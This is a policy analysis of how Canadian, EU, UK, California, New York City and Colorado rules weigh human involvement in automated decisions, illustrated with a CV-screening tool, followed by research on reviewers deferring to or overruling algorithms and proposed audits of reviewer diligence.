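| 58 points | Below 62 | 60 points, 35.5%, Level II | 62 points, 36.7%, Level II |
| 40 points | Below 62 | 42 points, 24.9%, Level I | 44 points, 26.0%, Level II |
| 46 points | 62 with human override, 60 without | 48 points, reduced to 40.8, 24.1%, Level I | 50 points, no reduction, 29.6%, Level II |

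In the last row, the department removes both the officer and the possibility of overriding the system. Without the override, the project loses 2 mitigation points, if the current version still awards them. It then falls below the 80% threshold and loses the whole reduction, so its score rises by 9.2 points although the points from its risk answers rise by only 2. Near the threshold, the ability to override a system can matter more than whether an officer makes the final decision.

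These thresholds can also change when the Secretariat revises the questionnaire. An earlier page on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool mentions 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, fewer than today. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a workload of benefit claims, a score of 30 meant Level I. Another Government of Canada assessment, of a system for reducing a backlog of claims, gave Level II for a score of 27. The two departments probably used different versions of the questionnaire, so a system with a lower score on one version can get a higher level than a system with a higher score on another. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials in charge of the questionnaire call it a work in progress.

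### Autonomy and the EU's high-risk list

In the EU, human involvement is one factor the European Commission considers when deciding whether to add a use to Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 7 allows the Commission to add a use if it falls within one of the annex's eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The European Parliament and the Council can object to an addition.

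Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria that the Commission must consider when judging a system's risk. One is how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override a decision or recommendation that could cause harm. Others include how widely the system is used, whether it has already caused harm, how many people it could affect, how dependent they are on the result, and whether the result can easily be corrected. The criteria also include the system's benefits and the protection that existing law provides.

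Software that sets car insurance premiums is not on the list. If the Commission wanted to add it, and considered car insurance an essential service, it could point out that insurers usually accept the software's price without a person looking at it, and that drivers cannot opt out because the law requires them to be insured. An insurer could reply that competition gives drivers other offers and that staff can correct a mistaken price. The Commission would weigh these arguments once for the whole market.

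If the Commission then added the use, an insurer whose staff checked every premium would still have to follow the high-risk rules unless its software met the filter. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as this does not lower the overall level of protection. If insurers generally went back to having people set prices, they could ask the Commission to remove the use.

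EU legislators were stricter than the Canadian Treasury Board about reversible mistakes. Under Article 7(2), the Commission may not treat an outcome as easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights. If a hiring score discriminated against someone, advisers' ability to undo it would therefore count for little.

Weighing human involvement at this stage has practical advantages because the Commission can collect evidence from many companies and has no product of its own to classify. It can look at how people usually use a type of software, including whether reviewers tend to follow its recommendations, while a vendor knows much less about its customers. But the Commission has to judge a type of use by its typical case, so the rule will fit unusual companies badly. It may also react slowly if companies replace human decisions with software within a year or two.

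### What weighing gains and costs

The recruiter who reads all twelve applications before looking at the AI's scores is using a system that is high-risk in the EU. In South Korea it would generally not be high-impact, which fits how little the scores matter. Canada's rules would cover the system if she worked for a federal department, but they might put it at Level I, where the requirements are much lighter. Her careful reading would contribute little to that, because most of the difference between a Level I project and a Level III project comes from the severity of the effects, the data and the technology.

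Canada's method is arguably more predictable. Two officials who give the same answers on the same version of the questionnaire get the same level, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the answers can depend on judgement, such as whether losing a job opportunity has "little to no impact" or a "moderate impact". A department can change its score by choosing one over the other, though the published results at least let outsiders see which answers it gave.

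Adding up points also gives human involvement the same weight in every system. If full automation adds 2 more points than partial automation, the difference is the same for a system that issues parking permits and one that decides on disability benefits. But an officer matters far more in the second case, where a mistake could leave someone without money for food. The Secretariat could multiply the points for automation by the severity of the decision, so that removing the officer from a benefits system would add more points than removing one from a permit system. The score would then better reflect the officer's importance and remain just as predictable, but departments would have an even stronger reason to understate the severity.

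A South Korean company considers all the factors together, so it can take this connection into account without a formula. But this makes the result less certain, and two careful companies with the same software and the same kind of reviewers could reach different, defensible conclusions. The judgment also has much larger consequences than in Canada. A South Korean company that changes the outcome by describing its reviewers generously avoids all the duties for high-impact AI, while a Canadian department that exaggerates in the same way usually lowers its score by a few points and stays at the same level.

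## Laws that stop applying when a person is involved enough

In Canada's points system, having a human decision-maker usually changes the result by a few points. Under some other laws, human involvement can exempt a decision from the rules entirely. EU and UK data protection law, California's privacy rules and New York City's law on hiring tools all work roughly this way, though they define "enough" involvement differently. Colorado's new law comes close to this approach without fully adopting it. None of these laws uses the term "high-impact", but each similarly separates cases that carry extra duties from cases that don't.

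### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A recital gives the examples of the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

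Article 22 is worded as a right but works as a ban, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may make a decision the article covers only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must normally be able to give their view, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The organisation must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

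Because the ban in Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an employer might avoid it by having a staff member sign all 600 rejections and saying that a person made every decision. The signatures would not change the tool's status under the AI Act.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that exception in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA after a private German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether consumers will repay.

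A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She then went to court in Wiesbaden, and the court there asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

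The CJEU worked through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. **There must be a decision.** The Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability.
2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** Computing the score was profiling, and SCHUFA did it automatically.
3. **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", which was enough.

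A score is therefore itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court did not have to examine how carefully bank employees worked, because it treated SCHUFA's scoring as the decision, and that happened before any employee saw the file. The employees' conduct matters only to the third condition, because a score they often departed from would not determine who got a loan.

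The Court also wanted to stop companies from avoiding Article 22 by dividing the work between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have made a decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

OQ did not win outright, because the ruling made SCHUFA's scoring unlawful only if none of the exceptions applied. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on scoring authorised the practice. In February 2025, in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the CJEU held that people can require an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

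Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the SCHUFA ruling to mean that human involvement at the banks did not matter, because staff followed the score in almost all credit decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, is more doubtful that a score is a decision, and notes that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. A score from the same agency could therefore fall outside Article 22 if a lender gave it little weight.

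For the screening tool, the judgment applies most clearly if an outside firm scores applicants on its own account and sells the results to employers. If the employer runs the software itself, it both makes the decision and has the explanation, so the argument about a gap is weaker. The Court's broad reading of "decision" may still cover the tool's recommendations, but the judgment does not settle this.

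"Almost all" is also hard to turn into a number. A recruiter who reverses 6 of the 600 recommendations follows the tool 99% of the time, and one who reverses 120 follows it 80% of the time. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the first recruiter is signing without reading or is reading carefully and using an accurate tool.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK inherited Article 22, then replaced it through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The screening tool profiles applicants, so a person's signature on its recommendation is weak evidence of meaningful involvement.

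Legislators did not define "meaningful" any further. The government can do so by regulation, with Parliament's approval, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises companies to watch for such regulations. The law firm also reported that the data protection regulator planned new guidance for spring 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public services written with the law firm Shoosmiths, says reviewers should be competent, act promptly and do more than a token review.

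Whether a person is involved enough now matters less in the UK than under the GDPR. UK employers may let the tool reject all 600 applicants with nobody involved, provided they inform the applicants and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The old ban on fully automated decisions remains mainly for those based even partly on sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. These decisions need explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. An employer could fall under the ban without expecting to, because people mention such things in CVs.

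The same section sets a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An approval button would provide that opportunity even if the official pressed it without reading anything. The drafters evidently chose not to apply this test, which nominal review could satisfy, to everyone else.

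### California: what the reviewer must know and do

Rules from California's privacy agency, the CPPA, cover software that handles personal data and completely or substantially replaces human decision-making. Software substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement".

Human involvement has three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must "affirmatively" review it along with other relevant information (Morgan Lewis, *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments*, 2025), and must have the authority to change the outcome. Clearwater's *CCPA’s New Era* calls this a high bar because it requires active analysis.

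If the employer gives the 600 files to a temporary worker who may overrule the tool but does not know what "62% match" means, his review does not count as human involvement, however conscientious he is. Review by a trained recruiter who understands the figure but needs a director's permission to depart from it does not count either. Understanding and authority are easier to check than whether review is "meaningful", because an investigator can ask for the training records and the delegation of authority. Whether the reviewer actually analysed a file is no easier to establish here than elsewhere.

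If the employer passes the test, it avoids all the duties for automated decisions, including giving notice, letting people opt out in certain contexts and explaining how the technology was used. The National Law Review tells organisations that they can use the technology and avoid "burdensome compliance activities" if human involvement is sufficient.

An earlier CPPA draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions. Under that wording, the rules would probably have covered a tool that recommended 600 rejections even if recruiters read every file. The agency dropped the wording from the definition after businesses and others had commented. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* reports that the state's Office of Administrative Law approved the final rules. Businesses have until 1 January 2027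 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

### New York City: how much the output weighs

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, in effect since 5 July 2023, applies only to hiring and promotion. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. The employer must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it.

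The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, narrowed this phrase to cases where an employer relies solely on a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

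This test depends on how much weight the output carries, not directly on how well a person reviewed it. A recruiter could read every file carefully, and the law would still apply if the employer's policy gave the tool's score more weight than any other criterion. Equal weight is not enough in New York, whereas in US federal agencies an AI score that counts exactly as much as a work sample can still be a principal basis for a rejection.

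Employers may therefore be able to avoid the law by the way they assign points. Suppose an employer gives each applicant up to 50 points for the tool's score and up to 50 for having the required experience. The two criteria have equal weight, so the tool seems to fall outside the law. But if 950 of 1,000 applicants have the experience, the tool's score alone determines the order of those 950. The employer could still argue from the wording of the rule that the law doesn't apply, even though it selected mostly by the tool's score.

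### Colorado: influence first, review afterwards

From 1 January 2027, Colorado's law applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision about a person. The text that the Colorado General Assembly passed requires the output to be more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision and to affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. It excludes incidental, trivial or clerical uses, as well as tools that only summarise or organise information for a person without producing a score or recommendation that materially influences the result.

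Legislators also defined "meaningful human review", but as a remedy for the person affected. The reviewer must:

- have the authority to change the decision
- have training
- consider the available primary evidence
- understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output
- not "default to the system output"

A rejected applicant can ask for this review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the statute, an employer that carries out the review before the rejection is still not exempt. Colorado's threshold is therefore the lowest among the US laws compared here.

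Human judgement may matter again under the attorney general's rules, which the statute requires by 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), the August proposal presumed material influence if a tool produced an output such as a score or ranking, the decision-maker saw that output or data the tool had screened, and the outcome was consistent with the output. A company could rebut the presumption, and might have to keep evidence that a person exercised independent judgement or relied on other documented factors.

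Colorado's Department of Law published a revised draft of its rules on 6 October, after more than sixty comments, and held a hearing on 26 October. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) describes that draft as still open to change. It also reports the department's view that the law does not apply to state and local governments, so the law would not cover a public employer in Colorado.

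Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption should be narrowed to match the statute. He also asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules, because the attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. On the consumer side, EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups urged stronger rules. The law might not take effect on schedule, because the AI company xAI has sued in federal court to stop it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

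### The five tests on 600 rejections

The table applies the five tests to two versions of the example. In the first, a trained recruiter with the power to overrule the tool reads each of the 600 files and writes her own reasons. In the second, a staff member signs the list without opening any of the files.

| Law | The recruiter reads every file | The staff member signs unread |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably outside, though agreeing with an outside firm's score almost every time could bring it in | Probably inside, most clearly if an outside firm does the scoring |
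| UK | Outside | Inside, but lawful with safeguards unless sensitive data is used |
| California | Outside | Inside |
| New York City | Outside only if the recommendation weighs no more than some other criterion | Inside |
| Colorado | Presumed inside under the August proposal, until the employer shows independent judgement | Inside |

The EU and UK rules apply to each decision separately. If the official reads 60 files carefully and barely checks the other 540, those 540 applicants have rights that the first 60 do not. An applicant's rights therefore depend on her place in the pile, and neither she nor, probably, the employer could say afterwards where the careful reading stopped.

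The recruiter who reads all twelve applications and only then looks at the scores should be outside these laws. Colorado's August proposal might still have made her prove it, because if the scores she saw agreed with her choice, the presumption would apply to her as it does to someone who had copied them. The obvious proof would be a dated note of her shortlist, written before she opened the tool.

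### What happened in New York

*Null Compliance* (2024), by researchers at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports, examines what employers do when they can decide for themselves whether New York's law covers them. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audits and notices, as job seekers would, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

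| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both. The researchers rightly do not conclude that about 95% were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover the one it uses, or may be waiting for an auditor. It may have sent its notices by email, or put the audit where the students did not find it. It may also be ignoring the law. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

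Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 267 employers with New York jobs the law covers. Coverage depends on how much weight each employer gives the software's output, so the law can cover one employer and not another that uses identical software. If 20 of the 267 used a covered tool, the 14 audits would mean that up to 70% had complied with the duty to publish. If 200 did, the figure would be at most 7%.

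The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs to comply. Other employers posted statements that they did not rely "solely" on such tools. This does not exempt them, because the law can also cover a tool that carries the most weight without being the only factor. One employer published a full bias audit, prefaced by a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

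These answers could mean that most of the 23 employers had people making the decisions, as intended, or that they interpreted the test to suit themselves. They had a reason to do the latter, because a bad bias audit can expose them to lawsuits. The audit reports impact ratios, each of which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law. The fine for not publishing an audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

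The published results are suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that standard. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then did not publish it. This suggests, but does not prove, that employers with bad results withheld them, and some may have justified this by saying the law did not cover them.

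The State Comptroller's December 2025 audit found the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", with poor complaint handling and inaccurate reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the audit period as July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a commercial compliance guide, reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the auditors found 17 potential ones. A vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, adds that the city had received two complaints and that only three of twelve test calls about the law reached the right place.

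The auditors' 17 cases are evidence that the city missed possible violations it could have found, but they are only "potential" violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Better complaint handling would not solve that, because applicants who never learn about the tool will not know to complain. According to *Null Compliance*, the law also does not let the department investigate on its own initiative or give anyone a formal way to challenge an employer's decision that the law does not cover it.

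### Rewarding review

One argument for this design is that Article 22's right to human intervention adds little if a competent person has just read an application and rejected it. Another is that the threshold gives employers a reason to hire enough recruiters and let them disagree with the software. The threshold also exempts software that only assists, such as a tool whose scores the recruiter with twelve applications consults at the end.

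LOTI notes that many decisions outside the UK's Article 22 are still subject to human review and transparency duties under wider data protection law or public-sector rules.

The argument is much weaker for New York's bias audit. The audit compares selection rates, which a recruiter who reads one file at a time cannot do, yet her involvement exempts the employer from it. It would make more sense if good human review removed only the duties it makes redundant, such as offering human intervention, and the audit still applied to any tool that ranks or rejects people.

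The other objection is that the employer decides whether its own reviewers are involved enough for an exemption, and an exemption usually removes the notice that might have prompted someone to check. This conflict of interest is worse than in a US agency, which has to write down why a presumed high-impact use does not qualify, while New York employers can say nothing. Colorado's presumption would put the burden of proof on the company, and an employer that cannot produce its recruiter's own reasons would lose. But this only matters if the attorney general brings a case, because no one else can enforce the Colorado law.

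## How to test whether human review is real

Careful human review can take a hiring tool outside California's rules on automated decisions and keep the same tool from being classed as high-impact in a US federal agency. Both outcomes depend on reviewers doing the work described in the paperwork, but a nominal review leaves much the same paperwork as a careful one. In some studies of recruitment, job centres and courts, reviewers copied the tool's biases. In others they often overruled the tool and made the results worse, though a few groups did better than the tool. An employer therefore has to test its own reviewers to find out whether their review works.

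### Reviewers who follow the tool

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the screening example. In it, 528 people in the US chose whom to interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. Each round had five CVs. Four were equally strong, two from white men and two from Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and the fifth was written for a different job. Participants had four minutes to pick three candidates, or about a minute for each qualified CV, the pace of a reviewer who gets through 600 files in ten hours. They did the first round without AI and then saw simulated AI recommendations, some neutral and some biased.

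Without AI, participants choosing candidates for high-status jobs favoured the white candidates 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They did so 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates. A moderately biased AI that favoured white candidates 74% of the time led participants to favour them 75% of the time. In some conditions, even participants who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards them.

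Because the four candidates were equally good, a participant who used the AI to break a tie made no mistake in that round. The unfairness appears only across many rounds. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that reviewers pass on a tool's bias, but weaker evidence that they overlook bad rejections. However, the researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%) because the participant had picked the candidate whose CV was for another job, although the AI never recommended him. The published results therefore come from the rounds in which people were paying attention. The participants worked online for a flat fee, and recruiters have more reason to read carefully.

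The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations by how fast people sort words and pictures. Employers shouldn't rely on the test as a remedy yet, because none of the direct comparisons behind the figure was statistically significant.

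Officials with real cases can be just as deferential. Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into groups, and clerks could reject its result. According to early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. They mostly accepted the result because they had no time to consider the decision in detail, but they also feared their supervisors' reaction if someone later questioned it.

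Such fears may be part of a wider pattern. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied US bail judges, who received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks a recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who released someone on the algorithm's advice might expect less blame if the person then committed a crime.

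### Reviewers who overrule it

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) found much less deference. In 2023 the researchers ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had performed well. One group decided alone, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

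Even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most of them would have earned more by following either AI every time. *Fair decision-making* (2024), a summary by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

That wording goes too far, because even weak influence from the AI spread discrimination. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. Reviewers often disagreed with the tool but still didn't cancel out its bias. The setting was artificial, though, and the researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

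Field data from Sweden avoid the first problem. The Swedish Public Employment Service uses an algorithm to predict whether jobseekers will find work within six months and recommend that they either search alone or join a support programme. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) analysed 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022. The booking system assigned jobseekers to caseworkers roughly at random, so Rambjer could estimate what would have happened if the caseworkers had followed every recommendation.

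The caseworkers did worse than the algorithm at directing support to the people who needed it most. Among jobseekers whom caseworkers left to search alone, the share who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm. Only 20% of caseworkers beat the algorithm on this measure, although it classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification.

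Rambjer doesn't think poor prediction explains the whole gap. Caseworkers were also supposed to consider who would benefit most from a programme, and when they overruled the algorithm because they thought someone would find work soon, they did better than chance. But departing from the algorithm was associated with lower employment overall, so the caseworkers' other aims did not visibly help.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the US bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. These judges made more use of relevant information that only they had and were less likely to overreact to striking events. The data cover a single US city (NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion,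 and Pretrial Decisions*), so the 10% figure may not hold elsewhere.

### Reviewers who improve on it

The most favourable evidence on hiring comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of suggested candidates, which they may use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs and compared how often qualified women and men were chosen, on a scale where 1 means equal rates. The software's lists alone reached at most about 0.7, compared with about 0.8 after recruiters had worked with the suggestions. Recruiters who ignored the software also produced fairer lists than it did, but those who looked at its suggestions first and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest lists.

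Recruiters chose when to use the software, so the jobs in each group may differ. Kaya also works for Jobindex. The study measures fairness between women and men, not whether the recruiters found the best candidates. Still, it covers 27 months of real work, which none of the experiments can match.

The recruiters' task probably matters a great deal. They viewed about 106 CVs per job on average, without seeing names, photos or gender, and had to find candidates themselves. An employee who approves a list of 600 rejections does none of this. The Danish results are a good reason to have recruiters search actively, but they are little evidence that sign-off is effective.

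### Green's case against relying on oversight

Before most of these studies appeared, Green (2021) argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments should stop treating human oversight as the main protection against bad algorithms. He surveyed 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents, and found that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies expect. He also found that, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because someone appears to be checking them.

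Green first criticizes laws that restrict "solely" automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the GDPR. These laws don't apply to most controversial government uses, because an official already makes the final decision. Where they might apply, they give agencies an incentive to add an official who approves the algorithm's decisions without real review. Other policies let officials overrule the algorithm, but most of the research he reviews shows that people make decisions worse when they do.

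Policies that demand "meaningful" oversight usually require three things, and Green objects to each. Reviewers must have authority to overrule the algorithm, but using that authority often makes decisions less accurate. They must understand the algorithm, but explanations can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. They must also weigh all the relevant information, but people still defer to automated systems after training and explicit instructions to check them. California later defined human involvement by nearly the same three requirements. The EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

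In *State v. Loomis*, Green's strongest example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no point in using a score that may only confirm what the judge would have decided anyway, and that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. OPM's wish that an official "would reach the same result" from the source documents raises the same question. In hiring, at least part of the answer is that a tool highlighting the right line in a long CV can save time without changing the decision.

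Green's own survey of the evidence includes an exception to his argument. An evaluation of a tool for screening child welfare reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff caught many of the algorithm's errors. The Danish recruiters and the best tenth of the bail judges are also exceptions. Much of his evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which reviewers cannot check when they decide. A reviewer can check whether an applicant has three years' experience against the CV, so oversight should work better there, although the participants who picked a candidate for the wrong job are a reason not to assume so.

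Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, argues that oversight serves fairness in several ways, and it counts accountability and empathy among the dimensions of fairness. A person can listen to an applicant explain a gap in her career, and the applicant may value that even if it doesn't change the result. This is a good argument for letting applicants speak to someone, but it doesn't support review by someone who spends a minute on a file and never meets the applicant.

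Green proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before starting. He does not want governments to remove the people and leave the algorithms running. Public approval of every hiring tool would be slow, and few agencies would accept it. Requiring evidence is much easier to adopt, and it matters most under laws that exempt tools with human review from other duties.

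### Four checks on the reviewers' work

An employer should first write down what its reviewers are supposed to catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, has a worked example of an AI that scores recorded job interviews. The example starts with the task's goals, risks and outcomes, and identifies the main risk as underrating applicants. For the screening tool, this could mean rejecting someone who has the three years' experience the job requires.

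Four checks then require little more than ordinary records. Failing one can show that a review was in name only, but a reviewer could pass all four and still miss most mistakes.

**Access to the underlying record.** The reviewer needs the application itself, not only the tool's summary or explanation. Most recruitment software can log whether someone opened a file. If the log shows that a reviewer opened only 150 of 600 applications, she can't have based her other 450 approvals on reading the CVs.

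Average time per case can hide the point at which a reviewer stopped reading carefully. A reviewer who averages one minute per file across 600 files may have spent five minutes on each of the first 60 and about 33 seconds on each of the rest. The employer should therefore plot the time spent on each file in the order she reviewed them. Very short times show that a review wasn't careful, since nobody can study a long CV in 20 seconds. Long times don't show that it was, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. This may happen often if she knows the employer wants to see ten minutes per file.

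**Authority to overrule.** A written right to disagree is not enough if disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. Swedish caseworkers had to record a reason for rejecting a recommendation of job search assistance, and they needed a committee's approval to choose that assistance against the algorithm's advice. Following the algorithm required neither. Given Rambjer's results, the committee may have prevented some bad decisions, but these extra steps make agreement a poor sign of what caseworkers think. An employer can compare the steps for upholding a rejection with those for overturning one, and ask what happened to the last few reviewers who overturned one. It can make the effort equal by requiring a short reason for both.

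**Reasons independent of the AI's.** Comparing the reviewer's reasons with the tool's will catch copying, but not rewording. It is better to have her record her own verdict before she sees the tool's recommendation. Doing this for every file would use up most of the time the tool saves, but the employer could do it for a random tenth of them.

Suppose the employer hides the tool's recommendation for 60 of the 600 applicants, and the reviewer rejects 51 of them, or 85%. When she can see the recommendation, she rejects 99%. Even with this small sample, the true rate for hidden recommendations is probably between about 74% and 92%, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. Her decisions depend on the tool's advice, even if every reason she writes is accurate. The test must also include some applicants the tool accepted, because otherwise she could guess that every hidden recommendation was a rejection.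 It doesn't show whether she or the tool was right about the applicants they disagreed on.

### Judging a sample again without the AI

To find out how many mistakes got through, someone has to judge some of the files again without knowing what the tool or the reviewer decided.

1. Draw 100 files at random from all 600 recommended rejections, including any that the reviewer overturned.
2. Mix in about 50 applications that the tool let through. If every file were a recommended rejection, the new judges would know the tool's answer without seeing it.
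3. Remove the scores, recommendations, signatures and reasons.
4. Have two people who know the job judge each file separately against the written requirements, with as much time as they need.
5. Count a recommended rejection as wrong only if both judges would have kept the applicant. If they disagree, a third person can decide.
6. Compare the results with the tool's recommendations and the reviewer's decisions.

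The test needs two judges because careful people disagree about borderline applicants. If the judges disagree on 20 of 100 files, the requirements are too vague to show that the tool or the reviewer got a particular borderline case wrong. The employer should then clarify the requirements before blaming either.

At ten minutes a file, two judges need 50 hours in total for 150 files, five times as long as the review they are checking. One judge with 100 files would need about 17 hours, but she would no longer be fully blind and nobody would catch her mistakes. An employer with twelve applicants for one vacancy should read the applications itself instead of running this test. For an employer that screens thousands of people a year, an audit every few months is a small part of the cost of hiring.

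### Six overturned rejections

Suppose the employer in the example runs the audit. Its reviewers spent one minute on each of the 600 recommended rejections and overturned 6. The new judges look at 100 of the recommended rejections and find 8 wrong.

If 8% of all 600 recommendations were wrong, there would be 48 mistakes. But the sample may have contained unusually many or few mistakes by chance, so the employer needs a range. The usual 95% interval for 8 errors in a sample of 100 runs from about 4% to 15%, or roughly 25 to 90 wrong recommendations among the 600.

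The reviewers overturned 6 rejections. Even if all 6 were real mistakes, they caught 24% of the errors if the true number was at the bottom of the range (6 of 25), about 13% at the middle estimate (6 of 48), and about 7% at the top (6 of 90). They signed off on the remaining wrong rejections, somewhere between 19 and 84.

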